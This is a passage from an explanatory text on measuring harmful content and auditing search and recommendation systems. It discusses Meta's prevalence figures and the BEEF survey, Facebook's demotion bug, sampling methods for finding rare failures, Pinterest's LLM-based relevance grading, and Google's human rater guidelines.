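Labelling mistakes also matter more when violations are rare. Suppose that 0.05% of views violate a rule, and that reviewers catch 90% of those but wrongly flag 0.1% of the harmless ones. They would report a prevalence of 0.145%, nearly three times the truth, and more than two-thirds of the views they flagged would be harmless. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the image-sharing site Pinterest's version of this audit and give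 a standard correction:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) ÷ (r − f)

Here r is the share of violations that the labeller catches, and f is the share of harmless views it wrongly flags. In the example, (0.145% − 0.1%) ÷ (0.9 − 0.001) recovers the original 0.05%. The correction requires good estimates of r and f, and a small error in f would badly distort the result. Pinterest prefers to monitor the two error rates and leave its main figure uncorrected.

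This kind of audit does not rely on engagement, but it still depends on the company's rules, so a post that upsets nearly everyone who sees it does not count toward prevalence if the policy allows it. Meta's figures also leave out private messages on Messenger and Instagram.

### Facebook's ranking failure

Facebook demotes some posts instead of removing them, which means they appear lower in the feed. It does this to posts from accounts that outside fact-checkers have repeatedly caught spreading misinformation, and to posts that software has flagged as possibly breaking a rule but nobody has reviewed yet. For example, if a false story had a ranking score of 0.30 and a family photo had a score of 0.20, halving the story's score would move it from above the photo to below it. These numbers are invented, and Facebook has not published how strong its demotions are.

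In October 2021, Facebook engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the feed. According to an internal report that The Verge described in *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), demotion had stopped working properly, and views of posts from repeat misinformation offenders rose by as much as 30% worldwide. The engineers couldn't find the cause at first. The surge faded after a few weeks but kept returning until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. They traced it to a 2019 change that had no noticeable effect for two years.

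The feed had also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. The internal report called this a "massive ranking failure" that had exposed up to half of all feed views to potential risks. The figure presumably counts views for which the safeguard might not have worked, and it doesn't mean that half of all views showed harmful posts.

Meta confirmed the incident but played down its size. Its spokesman Joe Osborne told The Verge that it had found problems with demotion on five occasions, which coincided with "small, temporary increases to internal metrics". He said that the bug had no meaningful long-term effect on those metrics and did not affect posts that qualified for deletion. He also said that very few posts are eligible for demotion, but gave no data to support this, as Carpenter (2022) complained in *Another Facebook mishap proves it’s too big to manage*. Both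 accounts can be true, because a 30% rise in a small category is a small rise overall.

The engineers noticed the failure from the amount of misinformation people were seeing, which they could recognise because fact-checkers had already judged the accounts. They knew something was wrong about five months before they had a fix, so detecting the failure was easier than fixing it.

It is unclear whether engagement metrics missed this failure, although the case is often used to argue that they miss serious ones. Neither Meta nor The Verge published any engagement figures, and Osborne didn't say which internal metrics had increased. Engagement metrics may have missed it because total clicks don't change if a demoted post returns and draws as many clicks as the post it displaces. If it draws more, as Zuckerberg has said borderline content tends to, engagement rises.

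Meta's published prevalence figures could also have missed much of it. Many demoted posts break no rule, so a reviewer would label them harmless. Quarterly reporting would have hidden some of the rest, because a 30% surge that lasts three weeks raises a 13-week average by only 7%. Pinterest measures prevalence daily and alerts an employee when a weekly change exceeds the audit's minimum detectable effect.

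### What Instagram users reported in 2021

Instagram also asked users directly about bad experiences, in a survey that grew out of work by its well-being team. The team called the survey BEEF, after the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework that supplied its list of issues. Arturo Béjar, who had earlier run user protection at Facebook, advised the team from 2019 to 2021 and later became a well-known critic of how Meta measures harm.

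In the survey, which ran from 27 June to 8 July 2021, Instagram asked a random sample of users about five issues each, chosen at random from 22, according to internal slides that became public as a court exhibit (Instagram, 2024). One question was "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" Users could answer that it had happened in the last seven days, that it had happened earlier, or that it hadn't happened. Those who reported any recent experiences then got follow-up questions about one of them, such as where on Instagram it happened and what they did about it.

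The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, obtained a copy. CCDH's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids* puts the sample at almost 240,000 people and gives these rates for the previous seven days:

| Experience | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Saw something false or misleading | 30.3% |
| Saw discrimination against people for their identity | 25.3% |
| Felt worse about themselves because of others' posts | 19.2% |
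| Received unwanted sexual advances | 11.9% |
| Saw someone harm themselves or threaten to | 6.7% |

An average of about 54,000 people would have received each question, so the sampling error on the 25.3% figure would be only about 0.4 percentage points either way. Bias is a bigger worry, because people with a bad experience may have been more likely to answer, and some may have reported older experiences as if they had happened in the last week.

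The most quoted result is that 51.6% of respondents had at least one of the issues in the past week. This figure overstates how many people encountered something harmful, because the 22 issues CCDH calls "harms" include seeing too many ads, having trouble posting a photo and the app crashing. It is also too low as a count of people with any of the 22 issues, because nobody answered questions about more than five.

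The results by age are more useful. At least one issue was reported by 54.1% of respondents aged 13 to 15 and 57.3% of those aged 16 and 17, but only 31.2% of those aged 45 or over. In the youngest group, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys said they had felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts, while more boys than girls said someone had bullied them (14.4% against 8.6%). The survey asked for age last, so these comparisons cover only the 67.5% of respondents who finished it.

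### From views to people

Around the same time, a Meta executive put the prevalence of hate speech on Facebook at 0.05%. CCDH contrasts this with the survey, in which a quarter of Instagram users had seen hate within a week. The survey figure is about 500 times higher, but it is the share of people who saw hate, while the executive's figure is the share of views that contained it.

Suppose that a fraction p of views violate a policy and a person sees n posts in a week. If each view is independent of the others, then:

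chance of seeing at least one violating post = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.05%, the chance depends heavily on how much the person scrolls:

| Posts seen in a week | Average number of violating posts | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 5,000 | 2.5 | 92% |

So a prevalence of 0.05% and a survey in which 39% of people report a violation could both be right. Meta's *Q3 2022 Integrity and Safety Reports* (2022) could confuse readers here, because it says prevalence shows "the likelihood that someone sees a piece of violating content". Prevalence gives that likelihood for a single view, not for everything a person sees in a week.

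Independence is unrealistic because a feed shows people more of what they and similar users have engaged with. If the same violating views went to only 5% of users, those users would see an average of 10 per week and everyone else would see none. Prevalence would still be 0.05%, but only about 5% of people would have anything to report. A random sample of views from a large platform rarely includes two from the same person, so it can't show whether violating views are spread out or concentrated. The two situations need different responses because ten such posts a week may do one person more harm than one post does to each of ten people.

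The survey gives some idea of the clustering, because people who reported seeing hate said they had seen it three to four times that week. They made up 25.3% of respondents, so if they averaged 3.5 encounters, the average across all respondents was 0.253 × 3.5 = 0.89. If everyone saw 1,000 posts that week, hate would account for 0.09% of views, less than twice Facebook's figure. If everyone saw 200, it would account for 0.44%, about nine times Facebook's figure. The comparison is rough because the apps are different and nobody has published how many posts these respondents saw, but most of the 500-fold gap could come from counting people instead of views.

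The same arithmetic can't explain the figure for sexual advances, because 68.6% of the people who received them said it had happened in direct messages, which Meta's prevalence figures exclude. Those figures could be accurate and still miss most of the problem.

### The dispute over what the survey showed

Béjar took the gap as a sign that Meta's definitions of harm were wrong. The conversion weakens this argument where it relies only on the size of the gap, but his case against the definitions themselves is stronger. The survey asked whether people had seen discrimination, a much wider category than posts that break Meta's hate speech policy. A reviewer may also lack the context to recognise bullying. "Nice shoes" looks harmless to someone who doesn't know that classmates have been mocking the same girl's shoes all week.

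In *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the suggestion of a conflict between the measures "absurd" and said the company acted on both surveys and prevalence. But Béjar and a former colleague said that managers who had built careers on improving prevalence were unreceptive. Stone also objected that the survey didn't precisely define an unwanted advance. Without a precise definition, the 11.9% is hard to compare with a count of rule violations. But whether an advance is unwanted depends on the person receiving it, so a stricter definition could exclude some of what the survey was trying to find.

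Engagement metrics should reflect some of these experiences, since 41.9% of people who saw self-harm content said in follow-up questions that they closed the app afterwards. But contact from fake accounts and unwanted sexual advances were the issues least likely to discourage people from posting. Impersonation, trouble uploading and losing access to an account discouraged them most. A team that ranked problems by their effect on posting would therefore give upload problems priority over unwanted sexual advances.

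The survey was also part of an experiment. Instagram gave it to ordinary users and to a holdout group, from whom it had withheld the well-being team's recent changes. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. Compared with the holdout group, fewer ordinary users reported disturbing violent images or trouble posting, but more had concerns about data privacy. Questions about specific experiences can therefore help a company decide whether to ship a change, even though general satisfaction scores seldom move enough in a test to guide that decision.

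### How the survey figured in the 2026 trials

Béjar testified in several trials over harm to young users, and the survey became evidence of what Meta knew. In New Mexico, Béjar presented results showing that about one in ten young teenagers had experienced bullying and one in five had seen sexual images. Meta's lawyers challenged the survey's credibility, according to Particle.news' *Meta Presses Key Witness Over Teen Harm Research* (which wrongly gives the whole sample's age as 13 to 15). The jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and set the penalty at $375 million.

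The judge later ruled in First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) that Meta's prevalence reports were insufficient to tell the public about the risks to young users, partly because the reports were hard to find. The court also cited testimony from Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness, that the reports measured Meta's performance against "its own ability to detect problems". That criticism applies better to a count of removed posts than to prevalence, because the reviewers who measure prevalence label a sample that includes violations Meta's software missed. Prevalence does, however, depend on Meta's own definition of a violation.

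The argument in Los Angeles was about how Meta had treated the research. The campaign group Tech Oversight (2026) quotes an internal message in which a Meta researcher mentioned an instruction to delete survey data and stop asking about emotions. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that the researcher was mistaken and that Meta still had BEEF data, but admitted he had never read the whole survey. The jury found Meta and Google liable and awarded $6 million, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature*.

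Béjar told a Tennessee jury in July that Meta had restricted the findings even among its own employees and never disclosed them to parents (Dinzeo, *Meta restricted internal study showing harms to young users, US jury hears*, 2026). In August, he testified in a federal trial in Oakland that young users had harmful experiences at much higher rates than Meta acknowledged publicly (OPB, *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement*, 2026). Both cases ended in settlements, so neither produced a ruling on the survey. The proposed Oakland settlement would require an independent auditor and prohibit misleading statements about safety features (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026).

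### Body-focused posts and teenagers

In an internal presentation from June 2023, which the New Mexico court quotes, Meta acknowledged that teenagers had worse experiences than adults and that "[t]een ranking is especially driven by engagement terms". Over the following school year, Meta's researchers combined a survey with an audit of what teenagers saw. Reuters reported the results in October 2025, in a story that Deccan Chronicle carried as *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*.

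The researchers asked 1,149 teenagers whether and how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. They then manually sampled what those teenagers had seen over three months. They looked for posts that prominently displayed certain body parts, judged body types or dealt with disordered eating, and also for other sensitive material, such as posts about risky behaviour, cruelty or suffering:

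| Share of what they saw | 223 teenagers who often felt bad | Other teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Body-focused posts | 10.5% | 3.3% |
| All sensitive posts | 27% | 13.6% |

At the rates in the first row, 1,000 posts a week would include 105 body-focused posts for a teenager in one group and 33 for a teenager in the other. An ordinary prevalence figure would have hidden this difference. If all the teenagers saw equally many posts, the average for the whole sample would be 4.7%, which describes neither group well.

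Meta's existing screening tools missed 98.5% of the sensitive content. The researchers found this "not necessarily surprising", because the company had built those tools to catch rule violations and had only recently started work on one for this material. Instagram's rules allowed these posts, so better enforcement software wouldn't have helped. Reviewers measuring prevalence under the same rules would also have counted the posts as harmless.

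The researchers wrote that they could not establish which way the causation ran. The posts may make teenagers feel worse, or teenagers who already feel bad may look for such posts. The feed may also show more of these posts to a teenager who lingers on them, whether or not the teenager wants more. A third factor could produce the same pattern. For instance, if girls see more fashion content and are also more likely to feel bad about their bodies, the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

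Stone said the study showed Meta's commitment to understanding young people's experiences, and that since July 2025 the company had halved the amount of age-restricted content it showed to teenagers. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan who reviewed the research for Reuters, called its method robust and its findings disturbing. She thought the research supported the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content. The difference in exposure is consistent with that, but the same difference would appear if those teenagers had searched for the posts themselves.

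An experiment could separate some of these explanations. Meta could reduce body-focused posts for a randomly chosen half of a group of teenagers and later ask both halves how they feel about their bodies. It already had the means to do this in 2021, when it gave the BEEF survey to a holdout group.

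## Drawing an audit sample that finds rare failures

Meta's researchers could compare the two groups of teenagers because they sampled what particular people had seen, rather than sampling from all Instagram views. The failures auditors can find depend largely on what they sample from and how often they sample each part of it.

### Choosing what to sample and saving it

The population is everything the audit's result should describe, and the unit is a single thing the auditor samples from it. In a ranked system, the unit can be a query, view, user or item, and the choice changes the answer. Liu (2019), in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, explains that YouTube weights all videos equally for questions about uploads, but weights each video by its share of views for questions about what people watch.

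Sampling users shows how many people a failure reaches. Dobi and colleagues suggest drawing users first and then some of each user's views, though Pinterest has left this to future work. For a search engine, auditors usually sample queries together with their results, because a judge can't grade a result without knowing the query.

The auditor then has to save the results as the user saw them. Rankings and web pages change, so a judge who repeats a search a week later may grade a different page. *Evaluating the retrieval effectiveness of Web search engines* (Lewandowski, 2014) compared Google and Bing in Germany, using software that stored a copy of each result before any judge looked at it. The software still missed some of what users would have seen, because it did not collect the news and video results that both engines mixed into their lists and failed to read some of Google's links.

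### How many draws it takes to find one failure

An auditor's chance of finding a failure follows the same formula as a user's chance of seeing a violating post. If a share p of results has a defect and each draw is independent, n draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a defect affects a share p of results, the chance that n random draws all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one defective result, this must equal 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, n is roughly 3/p. A defect in 0.2% of results takes about 1,500 random draws.

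The same arithmetic gives the "rule of three". If n draws contain no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. An auditor who reads 300 results and finds nothing wrong can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 1%.

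Suppose the defect occurs only in a slice with 2% of the traffic, where it affects 10% of results. Its overall prevalence is still 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2%, but auditors who draw 29 results from that slice have a 95% chance of finding it (1 − 0.9²⁹ = 0.953). The 1,500 random draws would include about 30 results from the slice, and the other 1,470 could not contain the defect.

This saving depends on knowing where to look. If a site has 50 slices of equal size and the auditor takes 29 draws from each, the total is 1,450, hardly fewer than before. The large savings come from small slices, which a random sample barely touches:

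| Slice's share of traffic | Overall prevalence, if 10% of the slice is bad | Random draws needed | Draws needed inside the slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 1,500 | 29 |
| 0.2% | 0.02% | 15,000 | 29 |
| 0.02% | 0.002% | 150,000 | 29 |

As with A/B tests, these sample sizes are too small if the draws aren't independent. Ten results from each of 150 queries make 1,500 results, but results for the same query tend to fail together. If the defect ruins the whole page for 0.2% of queries, 150 queries give only a 26% chance of seeing it. The sample sizes are also too small if judges overlook some defects. A judge who recognises half of them needs twice as many draws.

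Measuring how common a failure is takes far more work than finding one example. Liu's rule of thumb is that estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 100 bad items. The standard error of a count of rare events is about the square root of the count, so 100 items give a 95% margin of 1.96 × 10, or about 20 items, which is 20% of the count. If 0.2% of results have a defect, finding 100 of them takes about 50,000 random draws. For YouTube's rarer violations, simple random samples often contained no violating videos.

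### Why traffic-weighted samples miss the long tail

Many audits draw queries in proportion to how often people search for them. This is the right way to estimate the average quality of a search, but it covers only a small share of rare queries. Lewandowski took about 30 million searches from T-Online, a German web portal, sorted the queries by popularity and divided the list into ten segments with equal traffic. The most popular segment contained 16 distinct queries and the least popular contained 643,393.

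A traffic-weighted sample of 1,000 searches would include about 100 for those 16 queries and another 100 spread across the 643,393 queries in the last segment. People searched for each query in that segment about five times on average, so any particular one would have about a 1 in 6,400 chance of being in the sample. By the rule of three, finding no failures in the 100 searches from that segment would still be compatible with failures in 3% of its searches.

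Search engines also tend to do worst on rare queries. Divekar and Majumder (2026), in *PRECISE*, describe an Amazon shopping service in India where the most popular queries account for 50% of searches, a middle group for 25% and the rarest for 25%. They had a language model examine 1,000 queries from each group. The share with language problems rose steeply as queries became rarer, partly because many customers mix English with Hindi words written in Latin script.

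Giving every distinct query the same chance of selection causes the opposite problem. In the T-Online data, nearly half the draws would come from the least popular segment, and a sample of 1,000 would have about a 1% chance of including any of the top 16 queries, which make up a tenth of all searches. Lewandowski sampled from each of the ten segments separately so that the sample would include both popular and rare queries.

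### Sampling more where failures are likely

In stratified sampling, an auditor divides a population into parts, called strata, and draws a chosen number of items from each. The auditor can sample heavily from a small or risky stratum and still estimate the overall failure rate by weighting each sampled item by one over its probability of selection.

Suppose a site has a million views, of which 20,000 are in a risky slice. An auditor draws 500 views from the slice and 500 from everything else, and judges find 50 bad views in the slice and none elsewhere. The sample is 5% bad, but that overstates the rate for the whole site because half the sample comes from the risky slice. Each draw from the slice represents 20,000 ÷ 500 = 40 views, while each of the others represents 980,000 ÷ 500 = 1,960. The estimate is therefore 50 × 40 = 2,000 bad views in a million, or 0.2%.

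Without such weights, the overall score reflects how the auditor built the sample. *Scaling Dense Retrieval with LLM-Annotated Training Data* (2026) tests a shopping search engine on 1,439 popular queries, 21,185 moderately popular ones and 7,679 rare ones. The middle group makes up 70% of the test set, so it dominates the overall result whatever its share of real searches. The paper acknowledges this and gives results for each group.

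Risk-weighted sampling applies the same idea to individual items. In Pinterest's daily prevalence audit, a post's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from a safety model, plus a small constant. If two posts have the same number of views and scores of 0.9 and 0.01, the riskier one is about 90 times as likely to be drawn and, if drawn, counts about a ninetieth as much in the prevalence estimate. The score affects only which posts get checked, and a separate label determines whether a post breaks the rules. Dobi and colleagues report that, across three policies, risk weighting raised the share of violating posts in the sample by factors of 6 to 11 for the same number of labels.

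The small constant keeps every post's chance of being drawn above zero. If a post had no chance, the audit could never find it, and weighting the sample couldn't correct for its absence.

An auditor can also rely too heavily on the risk score. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, weighting by the score narrowed the margin of error by 46% compared with weighting by views alone. Squaring the score narrowed it by about another 15%, but raising the score to the fourth power made it 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. This happens because a violation with a low score almost never enters the sample, and when one does, its large weight shifts the estimate sharply. Even in the example above, one bad result among the 500 ordinary draws would nearly double the estimated prevalence, from 0.2% to 0.4%.

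For YouTube, Liu shows that the most precise estimate comes from sampling videos in proportion to their views multiplied by the square root of their probability of violating policy. If two videos have the same number of views and one is four times as likely to violate policy, it should be drawn only twice as often. Together with an adjustment for the number of videos drawn at each risk level, this rule more than tripled the number of violating videos in the sample and narrowed the margin of error by over 30%.

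The rule depends on an estimate of that probability, and estimates from past data can be wrong. If earlier samples found no violations among low-scoring videos, the rule may stop sampling them, even as people who upload forbidden videos learn what the classifier misses. Liu therefore recommends taking 10% to 50% of the draws from the ordinary distribution. These draws matter most when auditors are looking for unexpected failures, because a model trained on known problems won't necessarily give a new kind of problem a high score.

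Low-risk strata can also make an audit look more precise than it is. In one of Liu's simulations with 1,000 draws, the standard error from the usual formula averaged about 40% too small when no bad items turned up in the low-risk stratum. YouTube uses a different formula, the stratified Wilson interval, which works better when a stratum's count of bad items is zero.

### When to change the queries

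Labels are expensive, so audit teams like to keep the same queries. Astrakhantsev, Chittajallu and colleagues (2022), in *Stable and Semi-stable Sampling Approaches for Continuously Used Samples*, estimate that reusing labels for 1,000 queries in Bing's image search saves about 95% of the judgements over a month of daily measurement, because most results don't change from day to day. But within two or three months the queries no longer represent what people search for. Engineers who use the set to decide which changes to release also end up tuning the search engine to those queries, so the measured quality is higher than the real quality.

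One method gives each query a random number u between 0 and 1 and ranks queries by u^(1/w), where w is the number of times people searched for it. A query with u = 0.5 and 100 searches gets 0.993, while one with u = 0.9 and a single search gets 0.9. The top 1,000 form a traffic-weighted sample. The next month, the team updates w and draws new random numbers for a tenth of the queries, so the sample follows current traffic and many of the old labels still apply. The queries that are new to the sample are the valuable ones for finding rare failures, because checking last month's queries again can reveal new defects in their results but not existing defects in queries the team hasn't checked.

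### Pinterest's search audit

*LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (Wang, Whitworth and colleagues, 2025) describes how Pinterest's search team used stratified sampling in A/B tests to check whether a change had made results less relevant, even if engagement rose.

The team samples queries that people issued in both the control and treatment groups, and keeps the top 25 results from each group for each query. A language model grades every result from 1 (highly irrelevant) to 5 (highly relevant). Each list gets a score like NDCG, except that the ideal list is always 25 results with the top grade. Comparing two lists for the same query reduces noise, as it does at Airbnb.

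The researchers had trained the model on about 2.6 million human-graded pairs of a query and a post. It gave the same grade as a human 73.7% of the time and came within one point 91.7% of the time. For US queries, its grades produced list scores that averaged 0.005 higher than those from human grades, and the error was between −0.047 and 0.059 for 80% of queries. The differences between paired lists, which determine the test's result, had smaller errors. The rank correlation between model-based and human-based scores was 0.82 in the United States but about 0.61 in France and Germany.

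The model's grades partly depend on engagement, because its description of each post includes the queries for which users engaged with that post most. Wang, Whitworth and colleagues (2026) defend this in *Advancing Relevance Measurement with Vision-Language Models for Web-Scale Search*, arguing that such queries, pooled over all users, work as descriptions of the content. That is reasonable for judging a post's topic, but the model could also grade a misleading post as more relevant because it attracts clicks.

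Cheap labels let the team use more queries and stratify them by both topic and popularity. In a simple random sample, chance might produce too many beauty queries, and if those usually score well, the average rises even though search quality hasn't improved. Stratification sets each group's share in advance, which removes this error. The minimum detectable effect fell from 1.3–1.5% of the average score to 0.25% or less.

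The researchers report how the standard deviation changed at each stage. Since the minimum detectable effect is proportional to the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of queries, the last column follows from the other figures:

| Sample | Method of averaging | Queries | Standard deviation | Minimum detectable effect, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | Simple | 2,000 | 0.184 | 100% |
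| Stratified | Stratified | 2,000 | 0.096 | 52% |
| Stratified | Simple | 5,000 | 0.094 | 32% |
| Stratified | Stratified | 5,000 | 0.061 | 21% |

With the number of queries held at 2,000, stratification roughly halved the minimum detectable effect. Increasing the sample to 5,000 queries would normally cut it by a further 37%, but it fell by 60% because the standard deviation dropped too. The researchers also attribute that drop to stratification, which makes stratification the largest contributor, though they don't explain why it worked better in the larger sample. The table accounts for most of the reported improvement but not quite all of it, since 21% of 1.3% is 0.27%.

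Even a test this sensitive can miss a rare failure, because averaging dilutes it. If scores halve for 0.2% of queries, the average falls by only 0.1%. The team also compares results within each topic and popularity group, which helps if the failure is mostly in one of them.

Pinterest kept human labels for tests that change the relevance model used in ranking. Wang and colleagues say only that this avoids "potential bias". In their diagram, they call the judge a "relevance teacher model", meaning a model whose output trains a smaller one. If the ranker learned from the judge, it would share the judge's mistakes, and the judge would score those mistakes as correct.

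The 2026 version of the system also uses the images and matches human grades 82.9% of the time. Most of that apparent improvement probably comes from different test data, because a text-only model of the earlier type matched 80.8% on the new data. The larger change is that the cost of a label fell from about 10 cents to 0.002 cents, and the wait from two days to two hours. At that price, the 150,000 random draws needed for the smallest slice in the earlier table would cost $3 instead of $15,000, provided the model can recognise the defect.

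### Failures outside the sampling frame

The sampling frame is the list or log from which an auditor draws a sample, and a larger sample can't find failures outside it. Pinterest's frame includes only queries that both test groups issued. This excludes any query searched for only once, although Wang and colleagues call the restriction deliberate and not a bias towards popular queries. If k different people each search for a query once and the groups are equally large, the chance that both groups include it is 1 − (1/2)^(k − 1), which is zero for one search, 50% for two and 94% for five. At Amazon's Indian service, customers had searched for the vast majority of tail queries only once, so a frame like Pinterest's would exclude most of them.

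Meta bases its prevalence figures on the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views, and it doesn't sample every part for every type of violation. A harmful post in an excluded part can't be selected. A sample of views also contains only what the system showed users. An auditor looking for good job vacancies that the ranker placed on the fifth page has to start from a list of good vacancies and check where each one appears.

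Personalised results are even harder to audit. An auditor who retypes someone else's query gets results chosen for the auditor's own location and history. A company can avoid this by saving the original page, but outsiders usually can't see those records, so they often search from a fresh browser with no history. A fake bank helpline might appear only to people in one town who have recently searched for that bank. If an auditor elsewhere ran 3,000 searches from a fresh browser and never saw it, that would put an upper limit of 0.1% on how often it appears in searches like the auditor's, but no limit on how often it appears to the people it targets.

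## How human raters judge search results and recommendations

To grade an audit sample, search companies mostly use raters, trained contractors who judge results for queries that other people typed.

### One result and several raters

Suppose a British search team wants to grade the results for "renew passport". A rater sees the query, the searcher's language and location, and one result. The rater must first infer what the searcher wanted, which here is almost certainly the government's renewal page. Other queries are less clear. Craswell and Radlinski, who worked on search quality at Bing, point out that "florida songs" could mean songs about Florida or songs by the rapper Flo Rida, and that even trained experts struggle to guess which.

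The rater then reads the page and grades it on a scale, using a written guideline that defines each point. The government page might get a 3 and a hotel's home page a 0. The software hides which version of the ranking produced the result, so the rater can't favour the new one.

Raters make mistakes, so several of them often grade the same result. The team can average their grades, take the majority view or send disagreements to an adjudicator, such as a senior rater or a specialist. The choice matters most for rare, serious defects. Suppose the results include a convincing but fraudulent passport service, and each rater independently has a 40% chance of noticing the fraud:

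| Rule | Chance of catching the fraud |
|---|---|
| One rater decides | 40% |
| Majority of three | 35% |
| Adjudicator checks if any of three objects | 78% |

A majority vote does worse than a single rater, because two raters who were fooled outvote one who wasn't. The last rule works only if the adjudicator recognises the fraud once alerted. It also creates extra work, since about 3% of honest results need a second look if each rater wrongly suspects 1% of them.

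Recommendations come without a query, so raters need another way to know what a recommendation is for. For Target's bundles, they used the product on the page. Personalised feeds are harder to judge because, although a rater can check whether a post is false or abusive, only the user can say whether it was welcome. Milli and colleagues therefore had people rate their own timelines.

### How far raters agree

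Raw agreement is the share of results to which two raters give the same grade. It can be misleading when defects are rare, because two raters who pass nearly everything will nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each assigned their grades at random, keeping the number of each grade the same. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

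Suppose two raters each check the same 1,000 results and each call 20 of them defective:

| | Rater B: defective | Rater B: fine |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: defective | 10 | 10 |
| Rater A: fine | 10 | 970 |

The two raters agree on 980 results, or 98%. Since each called 2% of the results defective, they would agree by chance on 0.02² + 0.98² = 96.08%. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608) = 0.49. If each had called half the results defective, the same 98% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.96. If rater B had passed everything without looking, agreement would still have been 98%, but kappa would have been zero.

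The raters had 10 defective results in common, and chance would have given them 0.4, so a kappa of 0.49 doesn't mean they were half guessing. But each rater confirmed only half of the other's list, which matters a lot to a team deciding what to fix. Kappa also measures consistency rather than accuracy, so two raters who both trust a fake bank helpline count as agreeing even though both are wrong.

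### Grades and side-by-side choices

A rater can compare two whole pages of results and choose the better one, instead of grading single results. Google's *An overview of our rater guidelines for Search* describes a version in which one page comes from the current search engine and the other from a proposed improvement.

Douglas Oard, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, explained the trade-off between grading results individually and comparing them side by side as an expert witness for the US Department of Justice in the antitrust case against Google (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial Proceedings*, 2023). People score inconsistently, as Olympic diving judges do when they give the same dive different marks, but they are fairly good at saying which of two dives was better. Side-by-side tests can therefore pick up finer differences.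 They also cost more, because every new version of the ranking needs a new comparison, whereas a team can reuse the grade for a passport page each time the page turns up for that query.

A side-by-side comparison shows only which page raters prefer. If both pages put a fraudulent passport service first, raters may well report a tie. Grading each page against a fixed standard can show that both are bad.

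### Google's two scales and its IS score

Google publishes the document its raters work from. Google's *General Guidelines* (2025) runs to 182 pages, and TheGuideX's *Google Quality Rater Guidelines in 2026* (2026), a post on a search-marketing blog, puts the number of raters at about 16,000. The guidelines mainly cover two scales:

| Needs Met | Page Quality |
|---|---|
| Fully Meets | Highest |
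| Highly Meets | High |
| Moderately Meets | Medium |
| Slightly Meets | Low |
| Fails to Meet | Lowest |

Raters score how well a result serves the person who typed the query (Needs Met) and, separately, how well the page achieves its purpose, whatever the query (Page Quality). Page Quality ratings can catch a fraudulent passport service that matches the query perfectly, because the guidelines list a deceptive purpose among the grounds for the Lowest grade. The guidelines also explain how to look up a website's reputation, which should help raters identify a fraud other people have reported, but help less with a wrong dose on a respected health site.

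Raters have to represent people in their own region and set aside their own opinions. They must also turn off ad blockers so they see the page as most visitors do.

Google combines the ratings into an information satisfaction (IS) score. The version at issue in the trial, IS4@5, covers the top five positions, including features such as image blocks. The slides for the *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (2023) show that these positions are weighted 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, so the first carries 44% of the weight and the fifth carries 9%. The slides also quote Pandu Nayak, a Google vice-president, who testified that removing Wikipedia from the index would lower the score by roughly half a point.

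For comparisons, Google computes the score on about 5,000 queries drawn at random from its traffic. It hides them from its engineers, who might otherwise tune the ranking to them. Staff remove a few queries, including some that ask for inappropriate content, to save raters' time. Removing them has little effect on the average score but could exclude some of the searches that produce the worst results.

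### From a rating to a launch

Oard described Google's process as a funnel. Engineers first try an idea on individually graded results, which is cheap. If it looks good, they pay for side-by-side comparisons and then run a live experiment. A committee reviews all the evidence in a standard launch report. Oard couldn't recall seeing a ranking component's report that lacked a live experiment.

Human ratings and live tests correct each other's mistakes. A live user knows whether a search was for Florida or the rapper Flo Rida, while a rater may have to guess. Google's lawyers argued in *Defendant's Responsive Proposed Findings of Fact* (2024) that raters are harder to fool with clickbait. Craswell and Radlinski write that live tests often miss subtle problems with page quality. If two pages hold the same information but one is full of pop-up windows, visitors to either may find what they need,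 so a live test may not detect the difference.

The committee still has to use judgement. A drop in clicks, for example, may be good abandonment, where users find what they need on the results page without clicking. Google's staff can also inspect the individual ratings behind a total, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Can Drill Into Search Quality Raters Results To Learn More* reports that they sometimes find the raters were not quite right.

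### Holocaust denial at the top of the page

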